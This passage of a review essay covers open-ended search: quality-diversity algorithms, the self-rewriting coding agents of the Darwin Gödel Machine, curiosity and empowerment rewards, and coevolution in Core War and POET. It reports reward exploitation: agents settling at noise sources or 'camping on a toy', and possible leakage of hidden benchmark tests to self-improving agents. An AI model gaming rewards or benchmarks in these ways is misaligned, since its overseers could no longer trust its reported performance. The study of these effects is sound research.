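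MAP-Elites has an easier route because it also keeps small sets. The best one-point set is a red point, which touches 19 lines, while a blue point touches 11. The best two-point set adds another red point, and repeating this step leads to all 11 red points. The ordinary algorithm tends to discard these small sets because they touch fewer lines than the full blue sets.

Much of the search is idle despite this success. Sets with more than 11 points break the rules and score −1, but they still fill empty cells. Once the grid is full, 19 of its 31 cells contain such sets, so about 61 per cent of parents are invalid solutions.

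The second problem is set cover, where the task is to cover *m* elements with the collection of sets that has the lowest total weight. MAP-Elites finds a collection whose weight is at most ln *m* + 1 times the minimum, again in a number of trials that grows only polynomially. In some cases the ordinary algorithm needs exponentially many trials on average to get below 2^(*m*+1)/*m* times the minimum. For ten elements, the two factors are about 3.3 and 205.

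The proofs are less relevant to practice than the contrast suggests. For the problem with points and lines, the exponential average comes from an extremely rare start, in which one random candidate is an all-blue set and all the others break the rules. Copies of the all-blue set then fill the population, and escaping takes so long that this case dominates the average when *n* is large enough. If the proportions stay at 11 red points to 19 blue ones, the lower bound in the proof doesn't exceed one trial until there are more than 200 million points. The theorem shows that the ordinary algorithm can fail badly, but it is little evidence of how often that happens on problems of realistic size.

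The axis also suits the problem. Qian and colleagues prove their result by showing that MAP-Elites can follow the steps of a greedy algorithm, which adds the most useful item at each step. Someone who knows enough to choose this axis could run the greedy algorithm directly and get the same guarantee in at most about *k* × *n* trials. Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, had already proved the 63 per cent result for a slightly different version of MAP-Elites. They also showed that it can find the network of least total weight that connects a set of points, using the number of separate pieces in the network as the axis.

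### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests and an archive of earlier versions.

The members of the archive are coding agents, programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. The language model stays fixed, but an agent can rewrite the Python code around it, including its tools and the order of its steps. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system selects a parent from the archive. A separate model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent adds this improvement to a copy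 of its code, and the system tests the new agent on programming tasks.

A new agent enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. This is a pass mark, and an agent that barely meets it stays in the archive for good. The test score matters for the choice of parents. If an agent solves a share *α* of the tasks and has *n* working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

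1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, while one that solves 20 per cent has a weight of about 0.047. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are almost equally likely to become parents. Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, but it doesn't measure behaviour, so a near copy of an existing agent receives the full bonus as long as it has no working children.

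They ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench (real problems from software projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench. On Polyglot it rose from 14 to 38 per cent on a sample of 50 tasks, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. The agents had, for example, acquired more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

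| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always selects the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress. But this version always built on its latest agent, even if that agent was worse than its parent, so it could not favour good agents. The version that always builds on the best agent is a fairer test of simply following the score. It reached about 40 per cent on SWE-bench, ten percentage points below the full system. The full system's best agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents, and a search that always builds on the best agent would probably have abandoned them.

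The differences are uncertain because each version seems to have had only one run on SWE-bench, and an eight-point difference on the Polyglot sample amounts to four tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, which suggests that its result is fairly stable. The versions also differed in cost. One run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version without the archive.

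The model that proposed improvements had access to the benchmark's hidden tests, so agents might have learned the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the code and found no sign of this. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. The gains didn't always carry over to other language models, though. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent's score rose from 19 to 59.5 per cent, but the Polyglot agent's rose only from 35.6 to 36.8.

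Even in the full system, only 51.3 per cent of the new agents could still edit code, so a large part of the search was idle. In the versions without an archive or without self-modification, the share was 32.5 per cent. The benchmark also scores agents on the tasks they solve, regardless of cost. Zhang and colleagues report that the better agents were more expensive to run than the first one, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. An agent can raise its score by making several attempts at each task, and parent selection does not favour one that gets the same score with a single attempt. The system sets a time limit, but agents that stay within it gain nothing by using fewer resources.

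Work published in 2026 describes several successors. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure for whole clades (an ancestor and all its descendants). This could favour an agent with a mediocre score whose descendants do well. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents also lets agents edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, and calls the result fully open-ended. Even with an editable procedure, the search still has a target if developers judge the agents by how well they perform set tasks.

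### Whether this counts as having no fixed objective

MAP-Elites has a fixed objective in every cell, but no single ranking of all candidates. The designer chooses the quality measure and the grid before the run, and neither changes. If no quality is negative, no step can lower the QD-score, because the algorithm only fills an empty cell or replaces an elite with a better one. We can therefore describe the entire run as a climb towards the highest possible QD-score.

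Local competition is a less clear case, because a creature's score changes with its neighbours. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) notes that the niches in local competition emerge during the run and differ between runs, whereas those in MAP-Elites are fixed. But the creatures still compete on a quality the designer chose in advance, such as speed.

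As in novelty search, the designer's choice of behaviour measure can build in much of the target. Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015) found in *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* that how well different algorithms perform depends on how closely the behaviour measure matches the quality measure. *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019) presents a method meant to reduce this dependence by learning the behaviour axes from data.

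Quality-diversity therefore can't refute the claim that a system without a target is under no pressure to become efficient. Its robots become faster or more efficient because the designer rewards speed or efficiency in every niche. The results of quality-diversity do count against the assumption that a single target is the best way to keep a search productive. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored its agents on the same benchmark whether or not it always selected the best one as parent. Zhang and colleagues list the dependence on a single objective as a limitation, and suggest letting the tasks evolve together with the agents, as POET does with obstacle courses.

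## Learning agents rewarded for surprise instead of a task

In reinforcement learning, a single agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The most literal test of behavioural idleness is to remove the reward for the task, such as the score in a video game, and see whether the agent still does anything.

If researchers remove the task reward and put nothing in its place, every action earns zero. The agent then has, in effect, a constant utility function, and what it does depends on its initial settings. Researchers therefore usually substitute an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience. Some intrinsic rewards are high when the agent's observations are surprising, and others when they are predictable. Another, empowerment, measures how much control the agent has over what it will observe.

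### Prediction error as a reward

In one common design, the agent has a second neural network that predicts what it will observe next, and it earns more when the prediction is worse:

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here *x* is the current observation, *a* the action and *x′* the next observation. The function φ turns an observation into a list of numbers, called features, which the network *f* predicts. The agent keeps training *f* on what it observes, so the reward for a predictable event shrinks each time it happens. As in novelty search, the formula stays fixed while the events that score well change.

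Suppose there is only one feature and a robot has three options. If it stands still, nothing changes, so the prediction is correct and the reward is zero. If it opens a door, *f* predicts 3 but the true value is 5, so the reward is 2² = 4. Each time it opens the door again, the error halves. The robot can also toss a coin that sets the feature to 0 or 1. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so every toss earns 0.25.

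| Attempt | Stand still | Open the door | Toss the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Rewarding surprise discourages behavioural idleness because standing still always earns the least. But without unpredictable events such as coin flips, every reward would eventually approach zero, and a robot that had learned its whole world would have no reason to prefer one action to another. Researchers often divide the reward by a running measure of its spread, so small remaining prediction errors can still drive behaviour late in training.

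### Playing games without a score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested how well agents could learn from this signal alone. They used 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two mazes, two-player Pong and two physics simulations. In the main experiments, they recorded the game scores but didn't use them for training.

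The results depended on the choice of φ. The agent scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games when the features came from a network that learned to work out which action the agent had just taken, and in 70 per cent when they came from a network with fixed random weights. Random play is a low bar, and in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, an agent could score below it. In the best results, an agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros., found secret rooms and defeated bosses, and a simulated ant-like robot developed a kind of walk.

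Agents also learned to avoid dying, although nobody rewarded survival. Burda and colleagues had removed the signal that marks the end of a game, because it can reveal information about the task. Without it, losing the last life takes the agent back to the start, which it has seen many times and predicts well. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern, while running out of lives restores the full wall. Staying alive therefore leads to larger prediction errors. For the same reason, an agent would learn to die if what followed was harder to predict.

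In Pong, a single agent controlled both paddles, and its rallies eventually grew so long that the game software began cycling through background colours at random and stopped responding. Every point the agent won on one side it lost on the other, so it wasn't giving up wins to keep playing. The rallies probably grew for the same reason as in Breakout: a missed ball leads back to a familiar serve, while a long rally can produce less familiar positions.

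Burda and colleagues suggest that the games explain part of this success, because designers make them so that players keep seeing something new as they progress. The results are therefore good evidence that an agent can stay active without a task reward, but weaker evidence that its activity will be useful elsewhere.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared how well different intrinsic rewards helped agents build world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions. Curiosity did best overall when the model also learned to reconstruct its observations. But in visual tasks made up of recombinable parts, the agents that adapted best to new tasks were rewarded for novelty both within the current episode and over their whole lifetime.

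### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for prediction errors may stop in front of a television showing random static and stay there. The static never becomes predictable, so the agent would keep collecting reward without learning anything.

Burda and colleagues built a version of this thought experiment in a maze with nine rooms. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. When it was also rewarded for prediction error, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. They then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if trained for long enough.

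Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, considers this problem easy to work around with features that keep only what the agent can control. Such features should help against static that the agent can't affect. In the maze, however, the agent changed the channel itself, and the television slowed learning even with such features.

The same problem appeared in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with 24 rooms on its first level. The researchers made the game randomly repeat the agent's previous action, so an agent near a doorway couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through. An agent rewarded for prediction error as well as the game's score kept moving back and forth between two rooms and hardly searched the rest of the level. It scored 400 on average, compared with 2,497 for an agent without an exploration bonus.

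These scores come from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, who proposed a remedy. It uses the pair of networks that Salehi and colleagues later adapted for novelty search, one fixed and random (*f*) and the other learning to match it (*f̂*). The reward is the squared difference between their outputs for an observation:

i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The agent only has to reproduce a fixed function of what it already sees, and no longer has to predict what happens next. A coin has only two faces, so the second network soon learns the function's output for both, and the reward for tossing the coin fades.

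With this bonus, the average score in Montezuma's Revenge rose to 8,152. Even without the game's score, agents consistently found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21.

The remedy is only partial. Static can form far more patterns than an agent will ever see, so the reward fades only if the second network generalises from old patterns to new ones. Agents that had collected all the points they could get reliably also often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or getting on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations remain rare in an agent's experience because they are hard to reach.

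*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes the noisy television as an open problem. It proposes rewarding learning progress, which is how much learning from an event reduces the prediction error. The robot in the example would earn 4 − 1 = 3 for opening the door the first time and 0.75 the second time, but nothing for tossing the coin. The idea goes back to the early 1990s, but Burda and colleagues considered such methods computationally demanding and hard to scale. Learning progress also runs out once the agent has learned everything it can, even if the television is still on.

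### The dark room

Rewarding predictability instead ought to produce idleness, because an agent that gets the most reward when nothing surprises it should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Critics raise this "dark room problem" against the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that living things act to minimise surprise. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) extends the problem to any AI agent that maximises an internal reward. Such an agent's equivalent of the dark room is whichever state gives it the highest reward.

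Friston and two colleagues replied in 2012 that surprise depends on what an animal expects. The surprise of an observation is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the animal's model assigns to it. Suppose an animal's inherited model gives darkness without food a probability of 5 per cent and daylight with food a probability of 50 per cent. Darkness without food then has a surprise of 4.3 bits and daylight with food 1 bit, so an animal that minimises surprise will leave the dark room.

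This reply requires the expectations to stay fixed. If the animal learned them only from experience and spent 99 hours out of 100 in the dark, darkness would have a surprise of about 0.01 bits, and the room would suit it. Evolution could fix an animal's expectations, but they would then work much like a target. *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) describes agents based on Friston's theory as seeking policies they expect to produce preferred observations. Such agents avoid the dark room because they have preferences, so they provide little evidence about systems without a target.

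*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) tested agents that learn their expectations from experience. The method alternates between updating a model of how probable each observation is and training the agent to seek more probable ones. Without any task reward, the agents learned to play Tetris and Doom, keep a simulated humanoid from falling, and escape enemies in a maze.

All these environments change even if the agent does nothing. In Tetris, pieces keep falling, and clearing rows probably keeps the board closer to its usual state. Suppose a robot stands on a shaking platform. If it does nothing, it ends up in one of eight equally likely positions, so its average surprise is 3 bits. If it keeps shifting its weight, it stands upright 90 per cent of the time and leans to one side otherwise, which lowers the average to 0.47 bits. But if it could lie somewhere that never moved, its surprise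 would fall to zero. Surprise minimisers therefore become active when activity can make an unstable environment more predictable, but they still have an incentive to stay in a dark room if they can find one.

### Empowerment

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it observes later. Belikov gives the formula for one step as

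E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

*s* is the current state, *A* the action and *S′* the next state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, and *I* is the information that the action carries about the next state. The first *H* measures how varied the next state is, and the second measures how uncertain it remains once the action is known. If the action fully determines the next state, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different states the agent can reach.

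Suppose a robot can move up, down, left or right on a grid, and stays where it is when it hits a wall.

| Position | Possible next positions | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 4 | 2 bits |
| Corner of a room | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| End of a narrow corridor | 2 | 1 bit |
| Locked in one cell | 1 | 0 |

A robot that maximises empowerment will therefore leave a dead end even without being told where to go. A television showing random static doesn't increase its empowerment, because the picture doesn't depend on what the robot does. When empowerment is measured over several steps, it also counts places the robot can reach only with a key or a charged battery. Maximising it therefore favours getting the key and charging the battery, for much the same reason that an agent unsure of its goal values having options.

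An agent that looks too few steps ahead can miss the control it has over what happens. Belikov describes an environment where the agent chooses 0 or 1 twice and then observes only whether the two choices differed. When the choices are random, neither reveals anything about the result by itself, so the measured information for each step is zero, but together the two choices control one bit. Similarly, an agent that looks only one step ahead may see no advantage in picking up a key it will need ten steps later.

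Rewarding an agent for gaining capacity can leave its behaviour idle. If the reward is the empowerment of its current state, a robot that can also stand still may walk to the open floor, where it has the most options, and stop there, because it doesn't have to use any of them.

Belikov instead describes rewarding an agent for the information its actual choices carry, which is zero if it always does the same thing. The agent has to keep acting, but it doesn't have to achieve anything. A switch with 16 settings gives it 4 bits per turn, twice as much as it gets on the open floor, so it could keep turning the switch indefinitely, which Belikov calls "camping on a toy". Two agents can reward each other in a similar way by exchanging random messages and answering them predictably.

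*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) found that novelty-driven agents in simple grid-worlds could get stuck going back and forth between a few states. It also found that combining curiosity with empowerment had benefits that neither had alone.

### Language-model agents left without a task

Recent AI agents can also act without receiving reward while they run. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) connected coding assistants based on language models to a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents read descriptions of their surroundings and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. A program prompted them to continue whenever they stopped, but gave them no task. It reset the island every hour, but the agents kept their notes.

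The main experiment had 13 agents, each running for 30 hours. They built towers, climbed hills, laid out pictures with cubes and tested how thrown objects moved. Some also rested, taking no action and replying with a single full stop each time they were prompted to continue. One agent spent most of its time making patterns and never went onto a raised platform.

The activity was partly useful for later tasks. When Cloos and colleagues asked agents to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest point within an hour, experienced agents placed 10.3 on average, while new agents placed 3.5. In a contest to build the tallest tower, however, the two groups scored about the same.

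These agents stayed active, whereas Boudry expected models to sit there impassively when nobody asks them anything. But the agents received constant prompts, and developers had already trained the underlying models on fixed objectives. In the main experiment, a file also told each agent that it was naturally curious and easily bored. The result shows that a trained model can stay active without a specific task, but it leaves open whether activity can arise without any target.

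### Whether any of these signals rewards efficiency

None of the basic reward formulas penalises the use of time or energy, so saving them can raise the reward only indirectly, by letting the agent do something else that earns reward.

| What earns reward | Where the agent may settle | When saving resources helps |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | In front of a source of noise | When it lets the agent reach more events it can't predict |
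| Learning progress | Anywhere, once it has learned all it can | When it gives the agent more to learn |
| Predictability | In a dark room | When running out would lead to surprises |
| Empowerment | In a position with many options, or at a toy | When resources limit what the agent can do |

Montezuma's Revenge shows how weak this indirect pressure can be. The first level has four keys and six doors, and opening a door uses up a key. To finish the level, the agent needs two keys for the last two doors, so it must leave two easier doors closed. Burda and colleagues reported that their agent rarely found this strategy, because the bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh the immediate reward for opening doors.

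Empowerment can reward efficiency more directly. Suppose a robot in a long corridor has 10 units of charge and uses 2 units to move one cell. It can end up in 11 positions, which gives it an empowerment of 3.46 bits if only position counts. If it needs only 1 unit per cell, it can reach 21 positions, and its empowerment rises to 4.39 bits. But if the measure looks only five steps ahead, the robot can reach 11 positions in either case, so using less charge doesn't increase its empowerment.

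When there is no penalty for using energy, empowerment can favour wasteful movement. Belikov points out that an agent whose actions vary continuously can increase its empowerment by making larger movements, because random disturbances then hide less of their effect. If the movements and disturbances both follow bell curves, with standard deviations of σ and *N*, the outcome carries ½ log₂(1 + σ²/N²) bits of information about the movement. With *N* at 1, raising σ from 3 to 6 increases this from 1.66 to 2.60 bits. Designers can prevent this by limiting the range of movement or by subtracting a penalty for each action, but the penalty makes efficiency part of the objective.

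Belikov proposes an experiment, not yet run, that puts the limit into the environment instead. Each action would use energy, food would restore it, and low energy would make the agent's movements weaker and less predictable. An agent that maximised empowerment would then have a reason to leave its toy to find food, and to use less energy if that let it act for longer. This would resemble Tierra with equal time slices, where shorter programs spread because processor time was limited, even though nobody scored their length. Belikov adds that other agents could disrupt camping by competing for the same toy or making it less predictable, unless they divided the toys among themselves.

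## Coevolution and generated problems: whether growth continues

Competitors can keep an agent from settling into one habit, because a behaviour that beats its current rivals may fail against later ones. In coevolution this happens to whole populations, because each population's success depends on what the other currently does. The standard of success rises as the populations improve, without a designer raising it. Complexity and novelty might rise with it indefinitely, or they might level off, as program length did in Tierra and complexity did in Genesis.

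### Arms races

Faster hares escape foxes more often, so speed spreads among hares. Slow foxes then go hungry, so speed spreads among foxes too. Biologists call this kind of escalation an arms race. The Red Queen hypothesis holds that organisms have to keep evolving just to maintain their fitness relative to others. It is named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run to stay in the same place.

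An arms race creates pressure towards growth without a fixed objective, but it can make both sides less efficient. If foxes and hares become equally faster, the foxes catch as many hares as before while both species use more energy. The race also has a limit, because extra speed reduces the number of offspring a hare can have. Suppose that outrunning the foxes gives a hare one extra offspring, and that each step up in speed reduces its offspring by 0.1. After ten steps, a fast hare leaves no more offspring than a slow one that risks being caught, so selection no longer favours speed.

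Results against current opponents are a poor guide to progress. Foxes catch prey at the same rate whether both sides improve equally or neither changes. Populations can also cycle through the same strategies. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a population can switch from C to B to A and back to C, with each new strategy beating the one before.

### Telling adaptation from luck

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed a measure called evolutionary activity, which tracks whether new forms prove useful enough to last. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) give each component of an evolving system, such as a genotype, a counter that increases by one for every time step in which the component exists. Total activity is the sum of all the counters, and mean activity is that sum divided by the number of components present (the diversity).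 New activity covers components whose counters have only just reached a level that luck rarely produces.

They run a "neutral shadow" beside the real system to find out what chance alone produces. Whenever a creature reproduces or dies in the real run, a randomly chosen creature does the same in the shadow. The mutation rate is the same in both. Genotypes in the shadow therefore can't survive because they are better adapted.

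Suppose the two runs look like this after 100 steps:

| Run | Counters of the genotypes present | Total activity | Diversity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 90, 80, 20, 10 | 200 | 4 | 50 |
| Shadow | 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 100 | 5 | 20 |

Chance alone gives an average age of 20 steps, so the remaining 30 are evidence of adaptation. If the real run had also averaged 20, its genotypes would still have appeared and disappeared, but there would be no sign that any had an advantage. The shadow contains more genotypes here, as it often does, because nothing removes the poor ones.

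Bedau and colleagues sort systems into three classes. In class 1, activity doesn't exceed the shadow's. In class 2, new adaptations keep arriving but total activity stays within limits. In class 3, adaptations keep arriving and total activity grows without limit.

They applied the test to Echo, John Holland's artificial world in which agents gather resources, fight, trade and mate, and reproduce once they have enough resources to copy themselves. With rare interactions (a probability of 0.05) and a low metabolic tax (0.01), Echo did no better than its shadow. It reached class 2 at intermediate mutation rates when interactions were frequent and the tax was between 0.15 and 0.4. Competition for resources was part of the design throughout, but adaptation became detectable only when agents interacted often and the metabolic tax was higher. No run reached class 3.

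The fossil record did, because the number of families of organisms kept rising. But the comparison is uneven. Fossils have no neutral shadow, so Bedau and colleagues treated a family's appearance in the record as evidence that it was well adapted. Researchers also have more fossils from recent periods than from older ones, which makes diversity seem to rise more than it did.

Here, a statistic counts as unbounded only if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, stays above zero in the limit. The highest value must therefore grow at least in proportion to time. A quantity that gains one unit whenever the length of the run doubles counts as bounded, even though it never stops growing. The definition concerns the limit, so no finite run can settle whether a statistic meets it.

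Results can also depend on whether researchers adjust for the amount of material in the simulated world. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) studies a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to the states of their neighbours. Versions with food or with dissipating matter showed more evolutionary activity than the basic version, but they also contained more mass. When the researchers divided activity by total mass, the ranking reversed.

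### Novelty and complexity as separate measures

A simple genotype that survives unchanged for a million steps gains as much activity as a complicated one. The MODES toolbox, which Emily Dolson and three colleagues published in 2019, therefore measures change, novelty, diversity and complexity separately. It first removes lineages that soon die out. Suppose the lasting types are A and B in one sample, B and C in the next, and A and C in the third. The return of A counts as change but not as novelty, because A has appeared before. A population that kept cycling through the same types would therefore score high on change and low on novelty.

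In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) criticise both sets of measures. They object that activity counters require researchers to choose the components in advance and may not register when a component acquires a new function. They add that some MODES measures make sense only in Avida.

Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, tracked complexity through a whole run of Tierra. Because his measure counts how many programs of the same length behave alike, he needed a test of behaviour. He put evolved programs together in pairs and treated two programs as equivalent if they interacted with all the others in the same way. This left 26 distinct types. Tierra has 32 possible instructions, so if *n* programs of length *L* are equivalent, the complexity in instructions is

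*L* − log₃₂ *n*.

The run lasted 6 billion executed instructions, and programs received processor time in proportion to their length. Programs grew from 80 to 526 instructions within the first 1.4 billion executed, but their complexity didn't rise. The handwritten ancestor was the most complex of the 26 types, with a complexity of about 70 instructions. A 236-instruction descendant had a complexity of about 64, and a 397-instruction descendant had a complexity of about 34. By this measure, more than nine-tenths of the longer program was structurally idle. Standish acknowledges that complexity might take much longer to build up in the unused parts.

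Such measurements take a lot of computing time. The full calculation took nearly eight years of processor time across many processors. Counting only the positions where a mutation changes behaviour took about three hours, but the full calculation gave a figure up to 58 per cent higher than this count.

### An arms race between programs written by a language model

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) staged an arms race in Core War, a 1984 programming game. Programs called warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells. Each tries to keep running while making the others crash, for example by writing a fatal instruction into the cell a rival will execute next.

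A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and mutated the warriors. In each round, MAP-Elites searched for a warrior that did well against the winners of all earlier rounds. The best one joined the list of opponents and stayed unchanged from then on. The opponents, and therefore the objective, changed only between rounds.

The score rewards both surviving and eliminating others. At every step, the warriors still running split a reward equally. Suppose two warriors fight for 100 steps and the reward is 0.02 per step. If one crashes after 40 steps, it scores 0.4 and the survivor scores 0.4 + 60 × 0.02 = 1.6. If both last to the end, each scores 1. Writing shorter code or using less memory doesn't raise the score by itself.

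Kumar and colleagues first ran a separate search against each of 294 fixed, human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3 per cent of the human-written ones, but each evolved warrior did so against only 27.9 per cent on average. Each search had produced a specialist that could beat its training opponent but typically lost to most of the others.

They then ran the arms race 96 times from different starting warriors and tested the winners against human-written warriors not used in training. The share that a winner could beat or tie with, which they call generality, rose over the rounds, even when new warriors faced only the most recent winner. A longer list of opponents mainly reduced cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. There were 77 per cent fewer of these cycles with ten earlier winners on the list than with one. Diversity within each round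 also mattered. When the researchers replaced the MAP-Elites grid with a single cell, the searches did worse, especially in later rounds.

The warriors' behaviour also converged. Kumar and colleagues used each warrior's scores against all the human opponents as a profile of its behaviour. These profiles became more alike across the 96 runs and changed less from one round to the next. The code did not become more alike, so different programs arrived at similar behaviour.

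Some of the slowdown comes from the method itself, because each added opponent changes the score less. The newest opponent is one of two in the second round and one of ten in the tenth. This doesn't explain why separate runs grew more similar, which the researchers had not expected. That convergence is weak, though, and based on their fitted curves, it would take an exponential number of rounds to complete.

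A moving standard thus produced more capable warriors than a fixed one, but seems to have narrowed the range of strategies. Ability was still rising when the runs ended. However, generality can't measure indefinite growth, because a warrior that beats every human opponent scores the maximum of 100 per cent.

The best warriors in the race ran many threads (parallel points of execution) but left most of the memory idle. Having many threads makes a warrior harder to beat because a rival has to halt every one. Covering more memory helped mostly among warriors with few threads. Kumar and colleagues call this analysis a rough heuristic because it averages scores earned against different opponents.

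### Competing networks in a Petri dish

In *Evolving Many Worlds*, Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026) studied worlds where several neural networks compete for the cells of a shared grid. Each network proposes changes to the cells, and the match between its attack values and its rivals' defence values determines how much of a cell it holds. A background process adds random changes that the networks must also withstand. Every network trains to occupy more territory while the world runs.

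Each network therefore has a fixed objective, to gain territory, though the best way to do so depends on the other networks. With this competition alone, worlds often froze, dissolved into noise or were taken over by a single network. After a takeover, every cell was occupied but nothing new happened.

Berdica and colleagues added selection between worlds. They kept 30 worlds running and, every five cycles, replaced the lowest-scoring quarter with altered copies of high-scoring ones. A world's score has two parts. The first is the distance between its statistics, such as each network's average share of the territory, and those of earlier worlds in an archive. The second is how much its appearance differs from that of the other current worlds, as measured with DINOv2, a neural network trained on images.

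Over 500 cycles, the worlds produced rotating spirals, blobs that changed shape as they moved, and clusters that ejected smaller clusters to colonise distant areas. The average score fell at first and then rose steadily. Selection favoured high learning rates and small batches of training data, which keep a network's behaviour changing. The original version with fixed settings produced noise, and a random search over settings produced some regular cycles. The researchers show these comparisons mostly through pictures, however.

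In worlds with seven networks, several coexisted in every frame, and the evenness of their shares averaged about 82 per cent of its maximum. The worlds scored less well on complexity, which the researchers measured by multiplying the variety of each grid by how far its pattern could be compressed, so that both a blank grid and pure noise would score near zero. The average score was 0.21, and the researchers describe the worlds as reaching a stable state between order and chaos. These results are evidence of continuing variety but not of growing complexity. The evidence for variety is itself somewhat uncertain, because the archive deletes its oldest entries and a form can count as new again once its predecessors are gone.

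### Breeding problems together with their solvers

In the worlds described so far, rivals supply the challenge. A system can also generate challenges directly by evolving problems alongside solvers. In 2019, Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), which does this with obstacle courses and simulated two-legged walkers.

POET starts with a flat course and one untrained walker. It then repeats three operations:

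1. It trains each walker on the course it belongs to.
2. It copies and mutates courses, for example by widening gaps or raising stumps, and admits a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. Among those that qualify, it prefers courses unlike earlier ones.
3. It tries walkers on each other's courses, and replaces a course's walker if another does better there.

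The second operation admits a new course only if the walkers' scores on it fall between a lower and an upper limit. A course with any gap in it may be impossible for walkers early in training and trivial for their descendants, so the same limits admit harder courses as the walkers improve. The third operation lets a walker trained on one course be used on another. A walker that learned to lift its feet on a course full of stumps may be the best starting point for a rocky one.

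Wang and colleagues used the same learning method to train new walkers directly on difficult courses that POET had created and solved, but the new walkers failed. On courses with wide gaps, they learned to stop at the edge, because falling in lost them points. The fixed objective had produced behavioural idleness. In a second comparison, the researchers raised the difficulty gradually from flat ground towards the target course, but this couldn't match POET on the hardest courses. POET also did much worse without the exchange of walkers between courses.

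The comparison has the same weakness as the one with Picbreeder. POET generated its own problems, and the tests used problems it had solved. A direct method might solve other hard courses that POET would never reach. The results show that detours can lead to solutions that direct training misses, but not that POET can solve any particular course someone needs.

POET's variety also ran out, because its courses combined only a few types of obstacle. A successor in 2020 generated landscapes with small neural networks, which can produce far more shapes. Its developers counted the courses that were suitably difficult when they appeared and that a walker later solved. The count levelled off for the original system but was still rising for the successor when the runs ended. The original course generator's inflexibility had therefore been one limit on growth.

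### Asking a language model what is interesting

A more flexible generator can keep producing new, learnable tasks indefinitely without teaching the agent much. If an agent can learn to fetch one log, it can probably learn to fetch two, then three, then four. A rule against changing the numbers would not help for long, because the next tasks might vary the colour of the logs or where they lie.

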